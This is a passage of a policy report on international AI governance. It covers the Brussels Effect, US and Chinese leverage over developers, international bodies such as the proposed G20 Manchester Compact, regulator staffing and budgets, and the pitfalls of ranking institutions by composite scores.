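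xAI's chatbot Grok shows how a company can choose both ways at once. In January 2026, after regulators in several countries objected to sexualised images of real people, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing, for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images only in places where they were illegal. One of these restrictions spread worldwide and the other stopped at the border, although both concerned the same product and much the same harm.

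Whether an EU rule changes a product worldwide often depends on the cost of making a separate version for Europe. Suppose a developer makes €500 million a year in profit from the EU, and a new EU rule requires an extra safety test that costs €20 million (all figures here are invented). Training a separate European model would cost €800 million, so the developer will test its one model, and customers everywhere will get the tested version. If the rule instead bans a feature that earns €100 million outside Europe, and switching it off for Europeans costs €2 million, the developer will switch it off only in Europe. EU rules should therefore spread more easily when they concern training and testing than when they concern features. Even when a rule does spread, foreign governments may not see the test results, because the developer reports them to the AI Office in confidence.

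Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung made a similar argument in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the most detailed application of Bradford's theory to AI. They distinguished changes that split a product early in its development, which are expensive, from changes that a company can add near the end. They expected parts of the AI Act to produce both forms of the Brussels Effect, and thought the de facto form was especially likely for large American technology companies selling systems classified as high-risk under the Act.

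That prediction has barely been tested, because the EU has postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung also wrote before ChatGPT, when the draft Act had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Most leading American developers have since signed the EU's code of practice, and California now requires safety frameworks much like those in the code. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such frameworks before the code existed, so the EU may have based its code on theirs.

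There is less evidence that governments are copying the Act. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels Effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that many potential imitators have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with Washington and Beijing. Colorado has also retreated from its 2024 law. South Korea is a partial exception. Like the EU Act, its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses and on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Chatham House's conclusion is about governments and leaves open whether companies apply EU safety practices to models they sell elsewhere. Researchers could check by comparing how a developer tests the models it offers in Europe with how it tests those it withholds.

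### Why a request from Washington can outweigh foreign law

A company's home government can reach its staff, bank accounts, data centres and future contracts. If OpenAI displeases the White House, it could lose its foreign customers before any judge has reviewed the case, as Anthropic did for 18 days in June 2026. Breaking the AI Act would instead expose OpenAI to a procedure that may take two years and to a fine it can challenge in court.

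That dispute began with a formal order, but OpenAI then limited access to GPT-5.6 after only a request. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, and that this was not the company's preferred long-term model. Hashim calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. The lack of standards adds to Washington's leverage in the short run, because a company that can't tell what the government will accept has to keep asking.

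The June order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also meets Bradford's fifth condition better than most EU rules do. It restricted foreigners even inside the US, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A rule based on users' nationality is much harder to apply to only part of a service than one based on the country they are in.

The US government can also protect its companies from foreign regulators. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against governments that impose certain digital taxes, fines and regulations on American companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the US. Both measures make it riskier for the EU to enforce the AI Act, though neither changes the law itself.

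EU and US law could conflict over model weights. The AI Office can demand access to them under Article 92, and the Commerce Department might treat handing them over as an export that needs a licence. A developer would probably accept a European fine, which it can survive, rather than break US export rules. Britain can't even threaten a fine, as the 17-day interruption of AISI's access showed.

The government's hold over these models has limits. The government wants the models too, and Hashim notes reports that the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos during the June dispute. Customers can also sue when the developer won't. Legion, a legal-technology company, sued the government, arguing that the restrictions on Fable and Mythos threatened the company's existence. The hold also ends once a developer publishes a model's weights.

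### What Beijing can ask

China's government has more formal power over its developers than the US government has over American ones. A company can't serve the Chinese public without the internet regulator's approval. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official permission.

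The Data Security Law could restrict what Chinese developers tell the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, the office sent requests for information to companies including some Chinese ones. If the Chinese government counts the office as a law-enforcement body, a Chinese developer might need the government's permission to answer fully. Without that permission, the developer would break Chinese law by answering and risk an EU fine by refusing.

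Chinese officials also use informal pressure. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the US. Moving a company abroad may not end the pressure. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

Companies that defy Beijing can face severe consequences. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. It would have been the largest share sale in history. A Chinese AI developer would expect at least as much attention. But there is no well-documented case of Beijing stopping a frontier model on safety grounds, and its requests to companies rarely become public, so its demonstrated use of this power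 is best recorded as "unknown".

### What the international bodies do

Most international bodies have no power over developers and little over their own members.

| Body | Members | Output | Duty on members | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators | None | First best-practice guidance, July 2026 |
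| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | An annual report | None on states | Appointed in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | None | First meeting set for Geneva in July 2026, the next for New York in 2027 |
| OECD reporting framework | Any developer that volunteers | Public answers to a common questionnaire | None | First reports published in April 2025 |
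| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, including non-European ones | A treaty on AI and human rights | Binding on those states once in force | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| US–China channel and dialogue | The two governments | Incident alerts and talks | Not yet specified | Talks planned for Shenzhen in November 2026 |
| G20 Manchester Compact | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | A proposed agreement on AI safety | None yet | Proposed standards due before the Miami summit in December 2026 |

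The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its new name replaced "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science", which CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links to a longer-term focus on comparable and rigorous methods. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The UK coordinates the network in 2026.

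In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, get the best performance out of a model, keep logs and make results comparable. The title of the document, NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), limits it to the automated evaluation of language models, a narrower subject than the network's name suggests. The members plan to turn next to AI agents, which were behind the worst incidents of 2026.

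The members have also run joint tests, including one of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists contributors from nine of the ten members, all except the US. NIST (2026) said that CAISI, the American member, would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". This is normal for a national agency, but it means that the member with the most leverage over developers does not treat the network as a neutral arbiter.

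The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue in August 2025 to cover only non-military AI. It appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. The panel summarises research without recommending policy, and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. Chatham House points out that the UN can't overrule its members on technology, and that its need for consensus tends to weaken their agreements.

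The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Developers describe how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers but doesn't check them. A developer that declines to take part misses a chance to look responsible but faces no other penalty. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round.

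The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only treaty on the list. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to come into force. The US, the UK, the EU, Canada and Japan have signed it, but signing alone doesn't bind them to carry it out. Its duties fall mainly on governments, which can choose how far to apply its terms to private companies. Before crediting the treaty with formal power, a rater should check the Council's treaty register for ratifications and then look for a national law that applies the treaty to developers.

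### The US–China channel

The US and China agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue. Their published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". More importantly, the White House gave no start date for the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

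In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and each needs technical staff to run the system. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

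The US doesn't yet meet the first of these needs, because no federal law requires developers to report incidents. The federal government could learn of an incident from the company itself or from California, but California usually gives developers 15 days to report, which is far too long for a hotline.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen talks would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is much easier than mutual inspection. Chatham House argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the US has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official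 quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while the UK holds the group's presidency in 2027. He first set out the plan at the UN on 22 September and compared it to the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Paraguayan news report *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (ABC Color, 2026). The new groups would agree on global principles, which each country would then put into practice.

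The plan became more urgent after AISI's two directors sent a letter dated 29 November. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

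Burnham published the letter the next day and called for agreement on four guardrails. As 10 Downing Street describes them, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

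These aims leave most of the hard questions open. "Independent experts can check" could mean a right to see the weights or an invitation to read a company's report. The compact would need to specify who chooses the experts, which models they can see before release, and what happens if a developer refuses.

The G20 has the right members for an agreement on frontier AI, since it includes the US, China and the EU. It makes up 85% of the world's economy (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). But it also includes Russia, it works by consensus, and its statements don't bind anyone. Asked whether Britain could get the US and China to agree on supervising AI, Burnham said that it "feels challenging" (Hornung, *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*, 2026).

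The comparison with 2008 is only partly encouraging. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, has no legal power over its members but reviews whether they carry out what they agreed. It could work because the main financial centres already had regulators with power over their own banks. For frontier AI, the US has no such regulator, and most G20 countries have no leading developer to regulate. The compact would have force if the US and China wrote its terms into their own rules. If they didn't, the other members could still make compliance a condition of entering their markets.

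The timetable is also a problem, because the leaders don't meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, in Manchester. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then. Leading developers now release new models every few months, so several generations will probably appear before anyone signs.

### Do bodies without coercive power matter?

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues make a strong case for loose cooperation in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025). They argue that no single organisation could keep up with AI, and that many overlapping bodies can adapt faster and keep working if one fails. They compare this with the internet, whose technical standards come from many organisations with no central governing body. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI governance, because a company has to follow the internet's standards to connect to anyone, while a developer can ignore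 a testing guideline and still sell its model.

Shared tests are the most practical benefit. If ten institutes test in compatible ways, a small country can use another's results instead of hiring its own testers, and a developer can't dismiss a bad result as the product of one institute's odd method. The joint exercises and the Seoul guidance show that the members can produce such tests. There is less evidence so far that a developer has changed a model because of a shared test.

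Agreed facts could help governments act together. Over 100 experts worked on the International AI Safety Report (2026), with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. A minister can cite it without relying on a company or a rival government. But LawAI gives two reasons this approach may suit AI less well than climate change. The UN's climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments, and climate scientists could get most of the data they needed, while AI researchers often depend on companies for access.

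The best evidence of pressure on laggards comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. Given the timing, the deadline probably influenced them, although no law enforced it. Governments also agreed in Seoul to work out shared thresholds for severe risk. CFG expected them to confirm these thresholds in Paris, but the Paris statement contained none.

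Sceptics can reply that publishing a document takes little effort, and that none of these bodies has yet changed a decision to release a model. The public record supports them, since national authorities or developers were responsible for every known delay or suspension of a frontier model between 2023 and early December 2026. A private warning between institutes might have influenced one of these decisions, but nobody involved has claimed that it did.

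Chatham House suggests that lasting international rules may come only after a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is obvious. If so, the most useful thing these bodies can do now is prepare. A government that needed to check a dangerous model within a week would be much better off if it already had agreed tests and a working phone line to Beijing. This defence of the bodies is plausible but untested, and it would fail if the tests didn't cover agents or if Beijing didn't respond.

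The ratings below are for cross-border reach on the 0–3 scale and again exclude capacity. They omit China's agencies because public evidence is lacking, and the Manchester Compact because it doesn't exist yet.

| Body | Formal power | Demonstrated use | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| US Commerce Department, over access to American models | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| White House offices, by request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
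| Network of institutes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| US–China channel | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI Office gets 2 for demonstrated use because foreign developers have signed its code and answered its requests, though Meta refused to sign. The White House offices get 2 for durability because a company that refuses them still has to fear the Commerce Department, but a new president could drop the practice. The network gets 1 for demonstrated use because it has affected how member institutes test but has no documented effect on a developer. A published case of a company delaying or changing a model because of a network test would be the first evidence that the network influences developers.

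## Staff, money and expertise: measuring capacity

The AI Office can demand a copy of a frontier model, but it then needs engineers to run the model, servers secure enough to hold it and lawyers to defend the findings in court. Capacity has at least eight parts, and a body that lacks one may be unable to use the rest.

| Component | What to measure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned staff | People working on the task, in full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one) | Answers to legislators, organisation charts |
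| Budget | Money for the task, per year | Appropriations, annual accounts |
| Pay | Salary offered, compared with a developer's pay for similar work | Job advertisements |
| Computing power | Chips or credits available for testing, and who controls them | Contracts, funding announcements |
| Security clearance | Cleared staff, and premises approved for secret material | Job advertisements, though governments publish little |
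| Legal staff | Lawyers available for cases against developers | Organisation charts |
| Time to hire | Months from application deadline to appointment | Job advertisements, appointment notices |
| Independence | How much money, access and recruitment depends on the companies it examines, and who appoints its head | Founding documents, accounts, declarations of interest |

### Counting the AI Office's staff

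In spring 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The other 100 or so include lawyers, administrators and people who promote AI in Europe, so the total is a poor guide to how many can assess a frontier model.

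Other counts of the whole office are lower. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put it at around 125. The European Commission's web page also says "more than 125", but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had already reported that number in autumn 2025. The October figure is therefore more likely to be out of date than a sign that 15 people had left. The office had planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160, so it fell well short if Virkkunen's figure is right.

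*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety unit had 36 people in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times count of about 40 in September. Vacancies or different counting methods could easily explain the gap.

The office is also due to grow. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that it was adding 38 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission had advertised contract positions in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models. The two units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected about 40 more positions to open during 2027. A comparison dated December 2026 should therefore count 71 people and list the 38 as planned.

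The new posts also come with new work. In its financial statement for the 2026 Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that supervising the additional AI products would take 53 full-time staff. The office would move 15 from existing work and recruit 38. Even if it recruits all 38, it might have no more people for frontier models than before, and possibly fewer. The Commission does expect some savings from having the same office examine a model and the products built on it.

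### Pay and time to hire

The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, with little tax to pay, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading developers can earn more than $1 million. The office can hire only EU citizens, and hiring takes several months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. At least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025.

AISI can pay more than the civil service usually does and can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. That gives it a larger pool of applicants, although foreign recruits may find it harder to get clearance for classified work.

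The search for a lead scientific adviser is a rough measure of how quickly the AI Office hires. Applications closed in December 2024, and Politis reports that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, by the start of August 2026. The post therefore took up to 20 months to fill after the deadline, during which the Commission published its Code of Practice for frontier developers.

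Expertise is harder to measure than headcount. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* counted years of experience at frontier developers, and found that within three months of its founding AISI had hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years. This is a better measure than the number of staff with technical degrees, but the experience goes out of date quickly, because someone who left a developer in 2021 gained it on models unlike today's.

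### Making budgets comparable

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for AISI but doesn't specify the period it covers, although it gives a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute's £23 million. If the £120 million comes on top of the roughly £66 million a year that Reporter.gr gives for AISI, AISI would have £186 million for a single year, £106 million a year over three years, or £96 million a year over four. Until the government publishes the period, the right entry is "£120 million, period unknown".

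Research and supervision also cost different amounts. Dividing £66 million by the 250 or so people AISI employed in August 2025 gives about £264,000 each, far above a normal civil-service salary, so much of the money probably pays for computing power and outside research. The Commission expected its 53 staff to cost about €5.8 million in 2027, or €109,000 each. The gap between the two sums therefore mostly reflects the difference between funding a research programme and paying staff.

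Five of those 53 people are national experts seconded from member states, according to the Council of the EU's document. They can do the same work as permanent staff, but they may return home and take what they have learned with them. Not all of the money is new, because the Commission planned to take it from other parts of an existing EU technology programme.

Donated model credits need a separate column. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million it is getting in public money. The credits don't go to AISI. They can only be used to run the donors' models, not to pay salaries, and their stated value probably reflects the price customers pay rather than what the credits cost the companies to provide.

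For American agencies, the best sources are the appropriation, which is the law by which Congress funds them each year, and the explanatory statement that divides up the money. According to press coverage, CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, but that figure needs confirming in those documents and updating, because the fiscal year ended in September. The Bureau of Industry and Security received $235 million for the same year, but this pays for controls on many goods besides chips. The bureau had only about a dozen export-control officers stationed abroad in 2025. Rating its capacity over chips also requires the number of agents who investigate chip smuggling.

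Independent evaluators publish less. METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, but that grant isn't its annual budget. As an American non-profit, METR files a yearly tax return that shows its income and spending. Companies House, the British company register, is the place to start for Apollo Research, a London evaluator that has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

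California divides the work under SB 53 between its emergency services office and its attorney general, but most of their employees work on other things. The number of posts requested for SB 53 is therefore more useful than total headcount, and it can be found in the state's budget change proposals, where departments request staff to carry out new laws. In the EU, member states must report their AI authorities' staff and money to the Commission every two years, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The first reports were due in August 2025, so the next are due in August 2027.

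| Body | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all staff | More than 140 | Spring 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | Spring to September 2026 | Stan; Pisonero Hernández; Uuk |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71 | About 1 August 2026 | Politis |
| AI Office, planned posts | 38 | Expected in 2027 | AP; Politis |
| AISI, staff | About 250, of whom 90 technical | August 2025 | Transformer |
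| AISI, annual budget | About £66 million | September 2026 | Reporter.gr |
| AISI, additional money | £120 million, period unknown | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| CAISI, budget | $10 million, unconfirmed | Fiscal 2026 | Press coverage |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, budget | $235 million | Fiscal 2026 | Congress's appropriation |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, officers abroad | About a dozen | 2025 | The bureau |
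| METR, grant | $17 million | 2024 | Audacious Project |
| Apollo Research | Unknown | – | Check its company accounts |
| California, staff for SB 53 | Unknown | – | Check budget change proposals |

### Forty staff and thirty companies

A simple check on an institution's capacity is to divide its staff by the number of companies they have to deal with. The AI Office has about 40 safety staff and has sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, or about 1.3 people per company.

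However, only about 10 of these companies received questions on safety. The ratio changes a lot depending on which staff and companies it includes.

| Staff | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in the safety unit | 30 that received any request | 1.3 |
| 71 in the safety and compliance units | 30 that received any request | 2.4 |
| 40 in the safety unit | 10 that received safety questions | 4 |

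The third row fits frontier safety best, but its figure of four people per company is an average. If the office assigned ten people each to OpenAI and Anthropic, the other eight companies would have 2.5 each. The ratio also doesn't show whether those people are engineers or managers, or how much work each company creates. A developer that releases a new model every two months needs more attention than one that releases a model once a year.

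### How many would be enough?

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He doesn't explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, attributes the same number to an open letter from eight think tanks. The letter may have adopted Pour Demain's figure, so it shouldn't count as a second estimate.

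Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff, Transformer reports. The 71 staff in August 2026 were about a third of that number. The New Indian Express reports that Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, also considers staffing far too low.

The Commission's estimate of 53 staff covers only the additional AI products. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a Commission presentation to member states, estimated that national authorities would need 117 staff to do the same work. That is just over four per country, which is a reasonable argument for centralising. The Commission supported its figure with a list of tasks, such as examining documents and handling complaints, but the list doesn't show how often each will come up.

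An estimate is easier to check if it starts from the expected workload. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Task in one year | Calculation | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports on 40 new models | 40 × 12 | 480 |
| Evaluate five models in depth | 5 × 8 people × 12 weeks | 480 |
| Run two formal cases | 2 × 8 people × 44 weeks | 704 |
| Follow up 50 incidents | 50 × 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,764 |

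If each person works 44 weeks a year, this work takes 40 people, not counting time for management, training or emergencies. Four additional formal cases would require another 32 people. Staffing needs therefore depend more on the number of cases than on the number of incidents, and anyone proposing 160 or 200 staff should say how many cases they expect the office to run at once.

### Outside help and what it costs in control

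The AI Office's scientific panel has 60 members, who advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The panel's 60 experts have other jobs, so they provide less capacity than 60 staff would. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would provide 600 days of work, less than three full-time employees would. Those days could still be very valuable, because they might come from people the office could never hire. But the office can't tell the experts to put aside their other work when a dangerous model appears. Their two-year terms end in mid-2028, perhaps before the first fine against a model provider, so a case could lose its main expert halfway through unless the Commission reappoints that expert.

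Contractors can work full time. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on AI safety, enough to pay for roughly 80 staff-years at €109,000 each. But a contractor may want work from the developers it examines, and it takes what it learns with it when the contract ends. Christoph notes that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even fewer than the staff of the office's own small unit.

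Shared software is the cheapest substitute. An institute that uses Inspect, AISI's free testing tool, doesn't have to build its own, and because the code is open, it can keep using the tool if AISI stops maintaining it. But a mistake in a shared test affects every institute that uses it. If ten institutes had run Zero Energy with its misconfigured router, they would all have gotten the same inflated result. And once a test is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or not.

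In each case, the body needs enough in-house expertise to judge the outside help it gets. Two or three excellent engineers who can spot a bad evaluation may be more useful to a small regulator than a large budget for buying evaluations.

### Dependence on the companies

An evaluator that depends on developers for money, access or recruits may be reluctant to publish a damaging result, which reduces its capacity even if its staff are excellent.

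METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. That is a sensible safeguard, but METR still depends on developers for access. Compulsory charges create less dependence than donations. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's AI office, recovers most of its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, and they can't stop paying after a critical report.

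Recruitment is a harder problem, because developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office's safety unit hired Simon Möller from Google, according to Transformer. Recruits like these know what developers can hide. They may also have friends or shares in their old companies, or hope to go back. So the criticism that safety institutes are too close to industry applies to recruitment as well as access.

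EU law requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to declare their interests publicly. British and EU officials may need approval to take a new job for up to two years after they leave. These rules help with obvious conflicts, but they do little about a tester who goes easy on a company because he might apply there in three years. Banning recruits from industry would probably do more harm than good, given how few qualified people there are. It would be better to keep staff away from cases involving former employers and to publish how many departing staff join developers.

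The AI Office has a different problem with independence, because it is part of the Commission. In the 2025 presentation to member states, the Commission argued that the office therefore doesn't have to meet the independence requirements that apply to national authorities. The arrangement gives the office access to colleagues who have enforced other digital laws, but it also means commissioners worried about American tariffs could delay a case that the office's engineers consider ready. Benifei has called for "operational independence" and more technical staff.

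The capacity ratings below use the same 0–3 scale as before.

| Body and task | Capacity | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, evaluation | 3 | Large technical staff; other institutes use its tools |
| CAISI, evaluation | 2 | More than 40 evaluations, but apparently a small budget |
| METR, evaluation | 2 | Does its own testing, but for few developers at a time |
| AI Office, information | 2 | Can question over 30 companies, but probably can't check every answer |
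| AI Office, evaluation | 1–2 | About 40 safety staff and little public record of testing |
| AI Office, enforcement | 2 | Can probably run a few cases, but not one against every main developer |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, checks abroad | 1 | About a dozen officers for the whole world |
| California, SB 53 | Unknown | No figure for assigned staff |

The AI Office's score is a range because of uncertainty about a single test. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos, following the American export controls, but doesn't say who in the EU did the testing. Anthropic had also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández. The AI Office deserves a 2 if its own staff carried out a thorough evaluation, but a 1 is fairer if it relied on ENISA or on Anthropic's results.

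## Combining the ratings without a misleading ranking

Now that capacity has been rated, the table below fills in the matrix of bodies and objects of leverage. Each row is one cell. A ± marks a rating that another rater could reasonably put one point higher or lower, "?" means unknown, and a dash means unrated.

The durability ratings for information and the row for Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) are new. The ratings follow the same reasoning as those for evaluation. The DPC is the EU's lead supervisor of personal data use at many large technology companies. Between 2021 and 2025 it looked at about 180 AI products, usually before launch and with the company's voluntary cooperation, according to the law firm William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026). Its recommendations aren't binding, but it can use formal powers if a company ignores them. In 2024 it obtained an injunction against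 X over the use of personal data to train Grok.

| Object and body | Formal power | Use | Capacity | Durability | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information: AI Office | 2 ± | 1 | 2 | 2 | Providers must answer, but lawyers dispute its reach over unreleased models |
| Information: CAISI | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | Developers show it unreleased models by agreement |
| Information: California | 2 | ? | ? | 2 | Developers must report, mostly in their own words |
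| Evaluation: AISI | 1 | 2 | 3 ± | 1 | Strong testers, but Washington interrupted their access |
| Evaluation: CAISI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | More than 40 evaluations, but no right to a closed model |
| Evaluation: AI Office | 2 | ? | 1–2 | 2 | Can demand the weights, but has about 40 safety staff |
| Evaluation: METR | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Needs each developer's consent |
| Rules: EU legislators | 3 | 2 | – | 3 ± | Only they can weaken the AI Act, though they can do it within a year |
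| Rules: California | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | Binding, but Congress could override it |
| Rules: China's CAC | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | Reviews public services, but not internal use |
| Rules: White House accord | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | Any signatory can withdraw |
| Rules: Anthropic | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | Others copied its framework but don't have to |
| Enforcement: AI Office | 2 ± | 0 | 2 | 2 | Can fine and restrict, but has only asked questions |
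| Enforcement: US Commerce Department | 2 ± | 1 | – | 2 | Suspended two models under powers of uncertain scope |
| Enforcement: California's attorney general | 2 | 0 | ? | 2 | Small fines, none yet imposed |
| Enforcement: FTC | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | Usually can't fine a first offence |
| Enforcement: Ireland's DPC | 2 | 1 | 2 ± | 2 | Can act only over personal data |
| Reach abroad: AI Office | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | Foreign developers answer it to keep a large market |
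| Reach abroad: Commerce, over models | 2 ± | 1 | – | 2 | Cut off foreign users for 18 days |
| Reach abroad: Commerce, over chips | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Repeated restrictions, but few officers to check them |
| Reach abroad: White House offices | 1 | 2 | – | 2 | Companies have complied with informal requests |
| Reach abroad: network of institutes | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | Affects how members test, but not what developers do |
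| Reach abroad: US–China channel | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | Agreed, with no known use |

### Why a single score misleads

Ranking bodies by their average ratings can hide their different strengths. If body A rates 3 on evaluation and 0 on enforcement, while body B rates 1 on evaluation and 3 on enforcement, B ranks higher with an average of 2 to A's 1.5, even though A is stronger on evaluation.

| Method | A | B | Higher |
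|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.5 | 2.0 | B |
| 0.75 for evaluation, 0.25 for enforcement | 2.25 | 1.5 | A |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 1 | B |

If evaluation has weight *w*, A scores 3*w* and B scores *w* + 3(1 − *w*), which is 3 − 2*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.6. Anyone who gives evaluation more than 60% of the weight will prefer A, and evidence about A and B can't settle whether 60% is too much. The ranking also hides how well A and B would work together.

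The standard guide to such scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It calls weights "essentially value judgements" and notes that equal weights are a choice too. Its main example is an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, which it recalculates with five sets of weights. Finland comes first or joint first every time, but South Korea ranges from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth.

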